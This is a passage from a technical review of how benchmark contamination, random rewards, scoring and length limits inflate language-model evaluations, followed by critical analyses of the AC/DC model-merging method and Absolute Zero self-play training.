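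The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of duplication, estimating from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples, including four rewritten copies of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, more than half of that gap arose because the clean model got worse in the last five passes. The rate also may not be realistic for MuSR, since the researchers took it from a benchmark of elementary exercises and found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data.

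Soft contamination is a particular risk for generated tasks because the language model writing them may unintentionally reword benchmark items it saw on the web. If a developer asks for a beginner's Python exercise, the model may well reword the nested-list problem. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that developers now deliberately rewrite training data in bulk, so closed training sets probably contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's.

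They also discuss the objection that a model may be useful even if it generalises poorly, as long as developers can bring every common task into the training data. This is a fair defence of the model but a weak defence of its score, because a benchmark is supposed to help predict performance on tasks that nobody thought to include.

### How much leakage it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how the effect of training on exact copies of a test set grows with the number of copies. They pretrained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The 5,000 competition problems in MATH require written solutions, not multiple-choice answers.

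With 10 copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, their scores jumped to the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the scores fell back to almost zero, however many copies the model had trained on.

This seems to contradict the result from Chai and colleagues, whose model did almost as well on reworded versions of leaked questions as on the originals. The results probably differ because Chai and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger model on multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were too small to solve competition problems at all, so they had no existing ability that training on leaked solutions could improve.

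Randomness in a model's choice of words also disrupts recitation. Evaluators often allow some randomness, which they control with a setting called temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A single wrong word can derail a memorised solution, and a long solution offers more chances for one. An unusually steep drop in score at a higher temperature is therefore a warning sign of contamination that is easy to check.

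If a benchmark's test set has leaked into training data, a model's score on it can fall even as the model improves. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's official training problems and measured how well they predicted the test solutions. Models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set improved, and those that had seen more got worse. But the same fine-tuning helped on problems with altered numbers in 14 of 17 settings. The contaminated models learned something about solving such problems while forgetting the leaked solutions. A contaminated model's ability may therefore have grown even if its benchmark score falls after training on generated tasks.

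Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, tried deliberate contamination on a larger scale. Their French-English models, called Gaperon, scored below competitors on benchmarks. To find out how much contamination would raise their scores, they trained a variant called Garlic, whose final training data included the benchmarks' test sets.

Adding test data to the training mix helped less than one might expect. Test data had to make up 16% of the mix before the 8-billion-parameter Garlic matched the average score of Qwen-2-7B, a model of similar size. Even after hundreds of passes over the test items, Garlic didn't reach perfect accuracy. Godey and colleagues think the ordinary text in the mix kept it from memorising everything. When they raised the share of test data above 75%, the model did memorise the items, but its scores collapsed if the wording of the prompt differed slightly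 from the training format.

Part of Garlic's improvement seems to come from learning the format. On MMLU, it scored 19 points higher than the uncontaminated variant when the prompt contained no worked examples, and 13 points higher when it contained five. Worked examples show a model what kind of answer to give, so they help less if it has already learned the format. Contamination also lowered a language model's ratings of Garlic's story continuations by about half a point for coherence, style and originality, but left the grammar ratings about the same.

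The most awkward result for studies of generated tasks is what happened on four benchmarks that Godey and colleagues had kept out of the leaked data:

| Benchmark not leaked | Uncontaminated | Garlic, 16% test data | Garlic, 50% test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CareQA (health care) | 39.4 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
| PROST (physical reasoning) | 32.8 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 74.0 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
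| ANLI (logical relations between sentences) | 40.5 | 39.8 | 40.2 |

The 17-point gain on CareQA may come from practice with multiple choice, from medical facts in the leaked questions, or from both. Either way, training on one benchmark's test items can raise a model's score on another benchmark it never trained on. Searching the training data for CareQA questions would not have revealed the cause. The other three scores barely moved, so a gain on one outside benchmark is not enough to show that a model has improved generally.

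Correcting a contaminated score afterwards is hard. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used the Hubble models, pairs trained identically except that one model in each pair also received test items. Given one leaked and one clean item, simple detection methods picked out the leaked one 52 to 56% of the time if it had appeared once in training, little better than chance. With 64 or more copies, they succeeded at least 97% of the time. Dropping the detected items from the test corrects the score only if those items are typical. If the hard questions leaked, the remaining test is too easy and the corrected score is still too high.

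### Rewards without information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards instead of rewards for correct answers. The model still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, so only about 8 of those points depended on the rewards being right. Rewarding wrong answers also produced a large improvement.

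Part of the explanation is that the starting score was too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when the prompt used the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations that these models had not learned in pretraining. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to its score without the template. Shao and colleagues report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that changing the default prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

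Shao and colleagues offer a second explanation. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, and it tends to be right more often when it does, even though nothing runs the code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers with such code rose from about 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards.

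Random rewards can strengthen a habit because the training algorithm, GRPO, limits how far one update can move the probability of each word, typically to within 20% of its old value. This limit is meant to keep training stable. Random rewards push the probability up as often as down while it is inside that range, but once it is outside, the limit cancels any push further away and leaves only pushes back towards the range.

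In an example from Wu and colleagues, a word with a probability of 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6. Its probability can leave that range in either direction, so the pushes balance out. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can only leave the range by falling below 0.68, and then the net push is upwards. Over many updates, the model becomes more likely to write whatever it already tended to write.

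Random rewards can also strengthen memorised answers if the model already tends to write them. Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. It completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

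Wu and colleagues then built a small task generator, RandomCalculation, which strings random numbers together into long arithmetic expressions. The model could not have memorised the answers, but it also hardly ever got every decimal right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would have taught it little. They gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer a and the correct answer b,

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

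where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 50 and the model answers 50.2, it earns about 0.90. An answer of 60 earns 0.40.

With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily on the RandomCalculation problems and beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, it improved slightly and erratically at best, and with inverted rewards it collapsed. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500 and that Qwen's general strength at mathematics does not. The claim about contamination is well supported, but ruling out general strength goes too far, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than being new. It tests long, exact arithmetic, where a habit such as writing code without running it would help much less.

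*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends the opposite view, using training problems that Qwen2.5-Math had not seen, as far as its authors can tell. But unseen training problems don't settle the question if the test is MATH-500, which contains the leaked items.

At first, random rewards seemed to raise scores only for Qwen models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse under random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after Qwen's release. The review also cites later work that found gains in other models. It treats the cause as an open question, but concludes that "benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful".

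A newer experiment suggests that this is not peculiar to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained no mathematics problems. Each prompt was an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning, followed by random tokens (words and pieces of words). The model's accuracy on real, held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens without the instruction had a very different result, so the gain depended on the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

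A gain of 48 points from meaningless problems and meaningless rewards can't reflect new mathematical knowledge. The model must already have been able to solve the benchmark problems but failed to, perhaps because it didn't reason step by step or give its answer in the expected format. A similar gain from training on thousands of carefully generated problems is therefore no evidence that the problems taught the model anything.

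### Scoring, length limits and checkpoints

Some gains come from how researchers run the test. In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues found that one of the mathematics scorers in EleutherAI's evaluation software, which many researchers use, marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct. With such a scorer, a model could gain many points by learning to write answers in the form the software recognised.

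Length limits can have the same effect. Evaluators usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens (4,096 in Wu and colleagues' experiments), and an answer cut off at the limit normally counts as wrong. Suppose an untrained model runs over the limit on 20% of problems and would have solved half of those with more room. If training only teaches it to be brief, its score rises by 10 points. A tight limit can also hide an improvement when training makes a model reason at greater length.

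Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score means testing repeatedly on the same questions, which *BAITBENCH* (2026) counts as a form of contamination. This inflates the chosen checkpoint's score, especially on small benchmarks. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of AIME's 30 problems, its score has a standard deviation of about 9 points between runs. The highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints will then score about 14 points too high on average. Averaging 16 attempts per problem reduces this bias to 3.5 points.

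An untrained model tested only once doesn't benefit from this luck, so the comparison favours the trained model. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing every checkpoint on separate validation data.

### Controls for a training study

These controls would let a reader judge whether training on generated tasks caused a gain, and what kind of gain it was:

- Start from more than one model family, including one with published training data. Give each model truncated benchmark problems to see whether it can complete them from memory.
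- Find the best prompt and answer format for the untrained model as well, and measure gains from that score.
- Train a control model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, with random rewards. Only the gain beyond this control can count as an effect of correct feedback.
- Search the generated tasks for rewritten test items as well as copied text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning.
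- If the developer controls pretraining, insert a few known test items on purpose. Wei and colleagues needed only about ten to calibrate a simple detector of memorised items.
- Test on fresh variants and on several far tasks in different formats, all of which the untrained model can do clearly better than by guessing.
- Give the trained and untrained models the same practice on the benchmark's type of task, then compare them again.
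- Report how many answers hit the length limit before and after training, and check the scorer on the reference solutions.
- Choose the checkpoint on held-out generated tasks and run the benchmarks once, at the end. Repeat the whole training run with different random seeds, since a single run can be lucky.

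## Evolving models and tasks together without a benchmark target

AC/DC (Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities) is the most direct attempt to apply Lehman and Stanley's case against objectives to language models. Dai and colleagues, who presented it at ICLR in April 2026, evolved a population of models alongside a growing collection of generated tasks. They used no benchmark scores during evolution, then tested the resulting models on eight ordinary benchmarks.

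AC/DC creates new models by mixing the weights of old ones, and it uses the tasks only to select which models to keep, not to train them. It is therefore closer to the maze experiments than to reinforcement learning. The method can improve models only so far because, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, it mostly recombines skills that the starting models already had.

### Breeding new models

A run starts from three fine-tuned versions of the same base model, usually one for general use, one for mathematics and one for code. It lasts 50 generations. Each generation keeps up to 16 active models and produces 8 offspring.

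To produce an offspring, AC/DC merges two parents. For every weight in the network, it takes the amount by which each parent has moved away from the base model and adds a mixture of the two to the base:

child = base + w₁ · (parent₁ − base) + w₂ · (parent₂ − base), where w₁ + w₂ = 1

The program draws the two shares at random. If a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in the mathematics model and 0.8 in the code model, and the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, the child's weight is 1.0 + 0.24 − 0.08 = 1.16. This only works for parents with a common base, because the same weight has different functions in unrelated networks.

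Merging alone would keep offspring within the range of their parents' abilities, so AC/DC also mutates them. It breaks each matrix of weights into separate directions, each with a strength, and adds random noise to the 256 largest strengths. This leaves the directions unchanged and does less damage than adding noise to every weight.

Each offspring then attempts the 250 active tasks, with at most 512 tokens per answer. Its skill vector has a 1 for every task it solved and a 0 for every task it failed. A judge model also checks the offspring's answers to three random tasks and discards the offspring if the answers are gibberish. This filter is a minimal criterion, like those Lehman and Stanley added to novelty search.

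### Keeping models that are good and different

Quality-diversity methods, which grew out of novelty search, reward a candidate for being both good and different. If AC/DC kept only the models that solved the most tasks, the population would fill up with near-copies of the best one, and if it rewarded novelty alone, it would also keep models that fail in unusual ways.

The method that Dai and colleagues use, Dominated Novelty Search, compares each model only with models that solve more tasks than it does. For a model x and a fitter model y, the distance is

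d(x, y) = 100 × (weight of the tasks that x solves and y fails) / (weight of all tasks)

A task's weight is the share of current models that fail it, so hard tasks count for more. A model's selection score is the average of its three smallest distances to fitter models. A model with no fitter rival gets a score of 999, so the best one always survives.

Suppose there are five models and four tasks. Two models solve tasks 1, 2 and 3. Another solves tasks 1 and 2, another only task 1, and the last only task 4. The task weights are then 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 2. The model that solves only task 4 has three fitter rivals, and all of them fail that task, so its distance from each is 100 × 0.8/2 = 40 and its score is 40. The model that solves tasks 1 and 2 scores 0, because its fitter rivals solve both of those too. AC/DC therefore ranks the model that solves only task 4 above the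 one that solves tasks 1 and 2, although it solves half as many tasks.

The distance counts in one direction only. A model gains nothing by failing what others solve, which closes the loophole in plain novelty search.

At the end of the run, AC/DC picks three or eight of the models it saved along the way, chosen so that together they solve as many of the generated tasks as possible.

### Writing and filtering the tasks

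Every five generations, the "scientist" model, normally Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes new tasks. It receives one existing task as a parent and three others for context. If most models solve the parent, the scientist has to write a harder task. If most fail, it has to write an easier one. If the difficulty is about right, it writes something new.

A judge model compares each new task with its three nearest neighbours in the archive and rejects it unless it is "interestingly new". The scientist then attempts each task that passes and has up to three rounds to repair it. If no model in the population can solve a task, the task's parent replaces it. About 1,000 tasks remain at the end of a run, and the filters reject about as many.

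In one run that allowed only harder or new tasks, the scientist mostly wrote harder ones for most of the run. By generation 45 the models were struggling, and the scientist added 48 new tasks but only 23 harder ones. The variety of the archive kept rising, though more slowly than at the start.

The accepted tasks include calculating the area of part of a circle, naming the fallacy in an argument and writing a position paper on genetic engineering. Three reviewers rated 45 generated tasks and 49 benchmark tasks without knowing which were which. They considered all but one of the generated tasks (97.8%) correct. They rated 68.9% of the generated tasks as unlike standard benchmark tasks and 37.8% as creative, compared with 10.2% and 6.1% of the benchmark tasks.

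"Correct" had a narrow meaning in that study, though. Reviewers were told to judge whether the instructions were clear and feasible and not to focus on implementation details, but evolution depends on those details. At least three of the ten example tasks in the paper have faulty scoring. One task is to write a program that finds the longest series of letters appearing in the same order in two lists. For A, B, C, D, E and the same letters reversed, the right answer is a single letter, but the scoring function requires all five, so it rejects every correct program. Another task is to explain the chemistry of water, but its criteria also require an account of photosynthesis, which belongs to a different question. In the third, the criteria require one agent to know that another has looked inside a box, although nobody has told it.

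These mistakes penalise good answers, and the filter for unsolvable tasks should remove some of them. A lenient judge does more harm, because it rewards bad answers. Dai and colleagues present a merged model's proof of Bertrand's postulate as a success on a task that all three starting models failed, but the proof is wrong. The postulate is that for every whole number n above 1 there is a prime between n and 2n. According to the model's proof, 2n! − 1 must have a prime factor in that range. For n = 3, that number is 11, or 719 if the factorial applies to 2n. Both are prime, so neither has a prime factor between 3 and 6.

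### Coverage and single answers

The main measure in the paper is Coverage:

Coverage = (questions that at least one of the N models gets right) / (all questions)

If all N answers come from one model, coverage is the same as pass@N. Adding a member to a group never lowers its coverage, however bad that member is. Eight random guessers cover about 90% of a four-option test, because all eight are wrong on only (3/4)⁸, or about 10%, of the questions. Each guesser still scores only 25%, and there is no way to tell which of the eight answers to trust.

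Dai and colleagues saw this problem and removed the options from MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). They dropped the questions that made no sense without options and had a judge model compare each answer with the correct one. Models can no longer guess a letter, but a group still benefits more than a single model from the judge's mistakes. If the judge accepts 2% of wrong answers, it will accept at least one of eight independent wrong answers 15% of the time. A group of eight models should therefore be compared with a baseline that also gets eight attempts.

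The paper makes such a comparison by having the general-purpose starting model answer every question eight times. It also compares the group with one answer from a much larger model. In a second set of tests, closer to how people use these systems, an automatic chooser picked one of the group's answers.

On average, eight evolved models beat the resampled model by 2.04 points of Coverage and the large model by 10.19. When the chooser had to pick one answer, the reported leads were +1.05 and −0.25. These averages aren't quite comparable. AC/DC also failed on a fifth family of models, Llama 3, and the results for individual families show that the Coverage averages leave Llama 3 out while the single-answer averages against these two opponents include it. Recalculating them both ways gives:

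| Average lead of eight evolved models, in points | Coverage, 4 families | Coverage, 5 families with Llama 3 | Single answer, 4 families | Single answer, 5 families with Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over eight attempts by one model | +2.04 | +0.81 | +1.98 | +1.05 |
| Over one answer from a large model | +10.19 | +8.80 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

The lead over resampling is small, whether or not each method is limited to a single answer. With that limit, the lead over the large model almost disappears, so most of those ten points came from having eight attempts instead of one.

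Even the near-tie with the large models overstates how well AC/DC did against them. The three large Qwen models scored between 8% and 11% on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score about 25%. They must have lost points for something other than a lack of knowledge, probably by exceeding the length limit or missing the expected answer format. If Qwen2.5-72B had guessed at random on GPQA, its average over the eight benchmarks would have been 1.8 points higher.

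On most of the benchmarks, a large model chose the final answer. In the instructions for the published code of Sakana AI's *AC/DC*, the script that picks the final answer connects to the port assigned to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. If the experiments used the same setup, the Qwen 2.5 result compares eight small models plus the 72B model with the 72B model alone, which scored about a point higher.

### Gains by model family

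The averages also hide large differences between families, which the table below shows. Its second column compares the best merged model with the best starting model on the family's generated tasks. The other columns compare eight evolved models with eight attempts by the starting models.

| Family | Gain on generated tasks | Coverage against general model | Single answer against general model | Coverage against all three starting models |
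|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | +10.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 | −2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +7.3 | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 3 | +5.9 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek | −2.4 | +7.0 | +7.9 | +6.7 |

Nearly all of the advantage over resampling comes from DeepSeek. Across the three Qwen families, the average lead over the general model is 0.4 points on Coverage and zero on single answers.

The last column is the hardest test because it divides the eight attempts among the three starting models, which shows whether evolution did better than using those models directly. In the Qwen families it did not, although the Qwen 3 result may rest on a typing error. The starting models are listed as scoring 95.4% on MBPP, the set of short Python exercises, where no other Qwen 3 result is above 86%. If the true figure was 85.4%, AC/DC would be half a point ahead. Dai and colleagues object that the division (three attempts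 each for the general and code models, two for mathematics) is arbitrary and could not be scaled up to dozens of experts. Both objections are fair, but they don't show that the evolved Qwen models are better than their starting models.

Merging succeeded with the DeepSeek models. The general chat model was weak at mathematics and programming. In eight attempts, it covered 35% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, while the evolved group covered 64%. MATH and MBPP together account for more than four-fifths of the group's lead. The specialised models had the missing skills but did badly elsewhere. The three starting models together covered only 55% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, fewer than the chat model covered in three attempts. Merging seems to have combined the specialised models' knowledge with the chat model's ability to follow instructions. Comparing the evolved group with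 a plain average of the three starting models would show how much of the gain required evolution or generated tasks.

The table also gives some reason to suspect overfitting to the task generator. Across the four families, the more a family's best model improved on generated tasks, the less its group gained in Coverage on the benchmarks. With only four families, this exact reversal would happen by chance one time in 24. The comparison is also imperfect because each family had its own collection of tasks, adjusted to its own level, and the first column measures one model while the second measures a group. The pattern doesn't prove overfitting, but it isn't what one would hope to see if improvement on the generated tasks reflected general improvement.

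Within a family, scores on generated tasks were more informative. Dai and colleagues compared three ways of picking the final eight models from the archive. The group that covered the most generated tasks had an average benchmark Coverage of 68.2%, compared with 67.4% for the eight models with the highest individual scores and 65.7% for eight picked at random. Scores on generated tasks could therefore be used to pick better groups without a benchmark, though part of the 2.5-point gain over random selection may have come from excluding botched merges.

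### Short answers and a familiar judge

Evolution clearly selected for brevity. A model that needed more than 512 tokens to reach its answer failed the task and was less likely to produce offspring. Dai and colleagues give the limit in the benchmark tests as 1,024 tokens in one place, but in another as 256 tokens for the four benchmarks with a judge and 2,048 for the rest. They note that most of the baseline answers to one GPQA question were too long.

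To measure the effect, they repeated the mathematics and code benchmarks with a much shorter limit. With the longer limit, eight evolved Qwen 2.5 models covered 88.2% of MATH, and eight attempts by the general model covered 88.6%. With the shorter limit, the evolved models covered 53.8% and the general model 39.8%, while the 72B model fell from 82.0% to 28.3%. The evolved models were about as good at mathematics as the resampled model but much better at reaching answers within the short limit.

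Dai and colleagues regard this as an advantage because a rule about length is easier to set than a new training objective, and it is one for anyone who pays by the token. But a tight token limit in a test can make a change in style look like a gain in knowledge, and half of the benchmarks in the main results had a 256-token limit.

In Sakana AI's code, the default judge for the same four benchmarks is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also wrote the generated tasks and graded their open-ended answers. The evolved models had therefore been selected over many rounds by the judge that later tested them, while the models they were compared with had not. The benchmark judge sees the correct answer, which limits how much a pleasing style can raise the score. Still, across the three Qwen families, the evolved groups led the resampled model by 0.9 points on the four judged benchmarks and trailed it by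 0.2 on the four that don't need a judge. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it is in the direction one would expect if length or the judge mattered.

### Against evolution on benchmark data

The most direct evidence for dropping benchmarks is a comparison of AC/DC with two other evolutionary methods, which chose models by their scores on benchmark training data. With eight Qwen 2 models, AC/DC reached an average Coverage of 69.00%, compared with 66.48% for Dominated Novelty Search on benchmark data and 65.42% for CycleQD, an earlier method from Sakana AI. AC/DC did better even on GSM8K and MBPP, although the other two methods had used training problems from those benchmarks.

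That is an impressive result for a method that used no benchmark scores during evolution, but the methods differed in more than their targets. The rivals selected models using 200 fixed problems, 50 from each of four sources, while AC/DC had more than 1,000 tasks on subjects from law to regular expressions. Only two of those four sources were among the eight test benchmarks, so the rivals were optimized for only part of the test. AC/DC also selected its final group for Coverage, the measure used in the comparison, while the rivals' groups consisted of models with high individual rankings.

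The averages leave out MATH, for which this comparison used a shorter length limit. Including it lowers AC/DC's lead over Dominated Novelty Search from 2.5 to 1.9 points with eight models and puts AC/DC slightly behind with three. The experiment is good evidence that a large, varied set of generated tasks can beat a small, narrow set of benchmark problems. Testing whether the other methods did worse because they used benchmarks would require giving them 1,000 varied benchmark problems and the same final selection as AC/DC.

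Dai and colleagues also tried to measure the benefit of changing the tasks as the models improve. Compared with a fixed set of generated tasks, changing them raised Coverage by 3.62 points with eight models but only 0.11 with three. However, for the fixed set they used the models from generation 5 of a normal run, just before the tasks first changed, instead of running evolution to the end. They argued that progress would have stalled there anyway, since Dominated Novelty Search on fixed benchmark data soon stopped finding new models worth keeping. That is plausible, but the run with changing tasks had ten times as many generations and far more models to choose from, and some of the 3.62 points must be due to that.

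### Stepping stones among language models

AC/DC's family trees contain a stepping stone of the kind the deception argument predicts. One model in a final group, from generation 17, had an ancestor in generation 14 that solved 47.6% of its tasks, fewer than either of its parents (52.8% and 48.8%). A method that kept only the highest scorers might have discarded that ancestor.

One example can't show that the detour was necessary, but Dai and colleagues also removed parts of AC/DC one at a time, using Qwen 2, and measured average Coverage without MATH:

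| Version of AC/DC | Three models | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.8 | 69.0 |
| Selection by number of tasks solved | 58.4 | 67.8 |
| No mutation | 59.7 | 67.8 |
| No check that tasks are new | 60.3 | 68.6 |
| No gibberish filter | 58.4 | 68.1 |
| None of these components | 58.5 | 62.0 |

Selecting by the number of tasks solved lowered coverage by 2.5 points with three models and 1.2 with eight. The effect was much larger in the hard maze, where selecting by score turned near-certain success into near-certain failure. It isn't clear that deception caused even the small drop in coverage. Coverage rewards a group whose members differ, so a method that selects for difference should score higher on it even if none of the stepping stones were useful. Checking whether the best single model also improved would be a better test of deception.

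Removing all the components at once lowered performance by 7 points with eight models, about twice the sum of the separate losses, so the components probably compensate for one another. For example, mutation can supply variety when selection does not. But most of these separate losses are around a point, and the standard deviation between two complete runs on Qwen 2.5 was typically 1.8 points on each benchmark. The paper's significance tests resample the benchmarks and not the runs, so they don't account for variation between runs.

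Changing the scientist, the model that writes the tasks, had a similarly small effect. A stronger model doesn't help if the instructions and limits suit another one. Qwen3-235B, which is larger and newer, often hit the length limit before finishing a task and produced only 555 tasks. Coverage with eight models fell from 66.9% to 65.5%.

### How benchmark-free was it?

Dai and colleagues' central claim holds. During a run, the program chose parents, survivors and the final group by their results on generated tasks, though benchmarks still had an influence before and around the run.

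Merging can pass on what the starting models memorised as well as their real skills. Wu and colleagues showed with Qwen2.5-Math-7B that the memorised material can include benchmark problems. Competing models from the same family have much the same training history, so comparisons with them are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

The choice of starting models also took some trial and error. The official Qwen 2.5 models for general use, code and mathematics merged very poorly, and the main experiment used code and mathematics versions made by other developers instead. Dai and colleagues looked for a way to predict such failures from the distances between the three models' weights:

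similarity ratio = (smallest distance between two of the models) / (largest distance)

The Qwen combinations that worked had ratios of 0.05 and 0.10, while the official Qwen 2.5 models had a ratio of 0.83 and Llama 3 had 0.79. But DeepSeek, the biggest success, had a ratio of 0.64. The rule therefore fits four of the five cases that inspired it, and it hasn't yet been used to predict a new one. If the team used benchmark scores to recognise a bad combination, then benchmarks helped to select the models. The team also describes a way to avoid this by counting how many offspring fail the gibberish filter in the first few generations. A high count reliably meant a poor final result.

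The four hand-picked tasks that started the archive are a more obvious link to the benchmarks. One is a word problem about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends. The same problem is the first training item in a copy of GSM8K on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. Another task asks for a function that finds the first repeated character in a string. A copy of MBPP on Hugging Face has an almost identical exercise with the same three test strings. A third is a multiple-choice law question in the style of MMLU.

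The GSM8K problem comes from the training set, so it doesn't leak a test item. The four tasks are a tiny part of an archive of 1,000, but every later task descends from them, so they can affect a whole run. Dai and colleagues repeated the Qwen 2.5 experiment with and without the repeated-character task. Eight models covered 93.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval with the task and 90.2% without it. On MMLU, they covered 67.8% with it and 73.3% without it.

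That one task determined whether AC/DC beat resampling. On MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and GSM8K, the run without it averaged 68.2% Coverage, compared with 66.9% for eight attempts by the general model and an average of 65.2% for the two runs with all four starting tasks. The paper's main results for Qwen 2.5 match those from the run without the task.

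## Models that write and solve their own tasks

AC/DC needed a separate, larger model to write its tasks, and it used those tasks only to decide which models to keep. In self-play, a model or copies of it write the tasks, attempt them and learn from the results. AlphaZero made this approach famous by playing board games against itself until it reached superhuman strength. The rules of a board game determine who has won, but a language model that writes its own problems needs some other source of right answers. What can go wrong depends largely on that source.

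### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a Python interpreter as the source of right answers. A single language model acts as the proposer when it writes a task and as the solver when it attempts one. Each task involves a program, an input, and the output that the program produces from it. One program in the paper sorts a list of n numbers, multiplies the smallest by n, the next by n − 1 and so on, and adds up the results, so the list [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 20. There are three kinds of task, and each hides a different part:

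- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and has to work out the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and has to find an input. Any list that gives 20 counts, including [20].
- **Induction:** the solver sees a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. The interpreter also tests it on hidden examples, so a program that merely lists the visible answers fails.

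For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program twice. It rejects the task if the program crashes, gives two different outputs or uses a forbidden module, such as the one for random numbers. Otherwise the output goes into the answer key. The key therefore matches what the program does, whereas some of AC/DC's scoring functions were wrong. Zhao and colleagues supplied one starting example, a function that returns its input.

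The interpreter checks only the final answer. In one published example, the solver reconstructed the weighted-sum program correctly but made an arithmetic mistake while checking it, and concluded that the list [5] should give 0 when the program actually gives 5. The program would still earn full marks.

To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt each task eight times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the two rewards are:

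solver's reward = 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

proposer's reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

(A further rule lowers the reward to −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and to −1 for a malformed one.)

A task that the solver gets right in 2 of 8 attempts earns the proposer 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A task solved in all 8 attempts earns nothing, and neither does a task solved in none. One success in eight would earn the most, 0.875, but the proposer can't aim for it reliably, because the number of successes depends on luck. If the solver's true chance on a task is p, the proposer's average reward is

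(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

which is highest when p is about 0.26. A nearly impossible task, with p = 0.01, earns only 0.07 on average because all eight attempts usually fail. The formula seems to favour the hardest tasks that are still solvable, but in practice it pushes the proposer towards tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four.

### What the training gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three code benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, with one answer per question. The table shows average scores before and after training.

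| Starting model | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

After self-play, the 7B coder model averaged 50.4 across code and mathematics, 1.8 points above the best rival, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on 57,000 curated problems. But the two started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Starting from the general version, which Open-Reasoner-Zero used, self-play reached 46.8, compared with 48.6 for Open-Reasoner-Zero and 46.3 for SimpleRL-Zoo, which was trained from the same version on 8,500 mathematics problems. With the same starting model, then, self-play without any human problems did about as well as training on a small set of them and somewhat worse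 than training on a large set.

The large mathematics gains deserve more scepticism, because most of the improvement just brings a raw base model up to the level that ordinary post-training reaches. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's own post-trained version of the model, scores 37.0 on the same benchmarks without any self-play. The two 7B models score only slightly higher, at 38.4 and 39.1.

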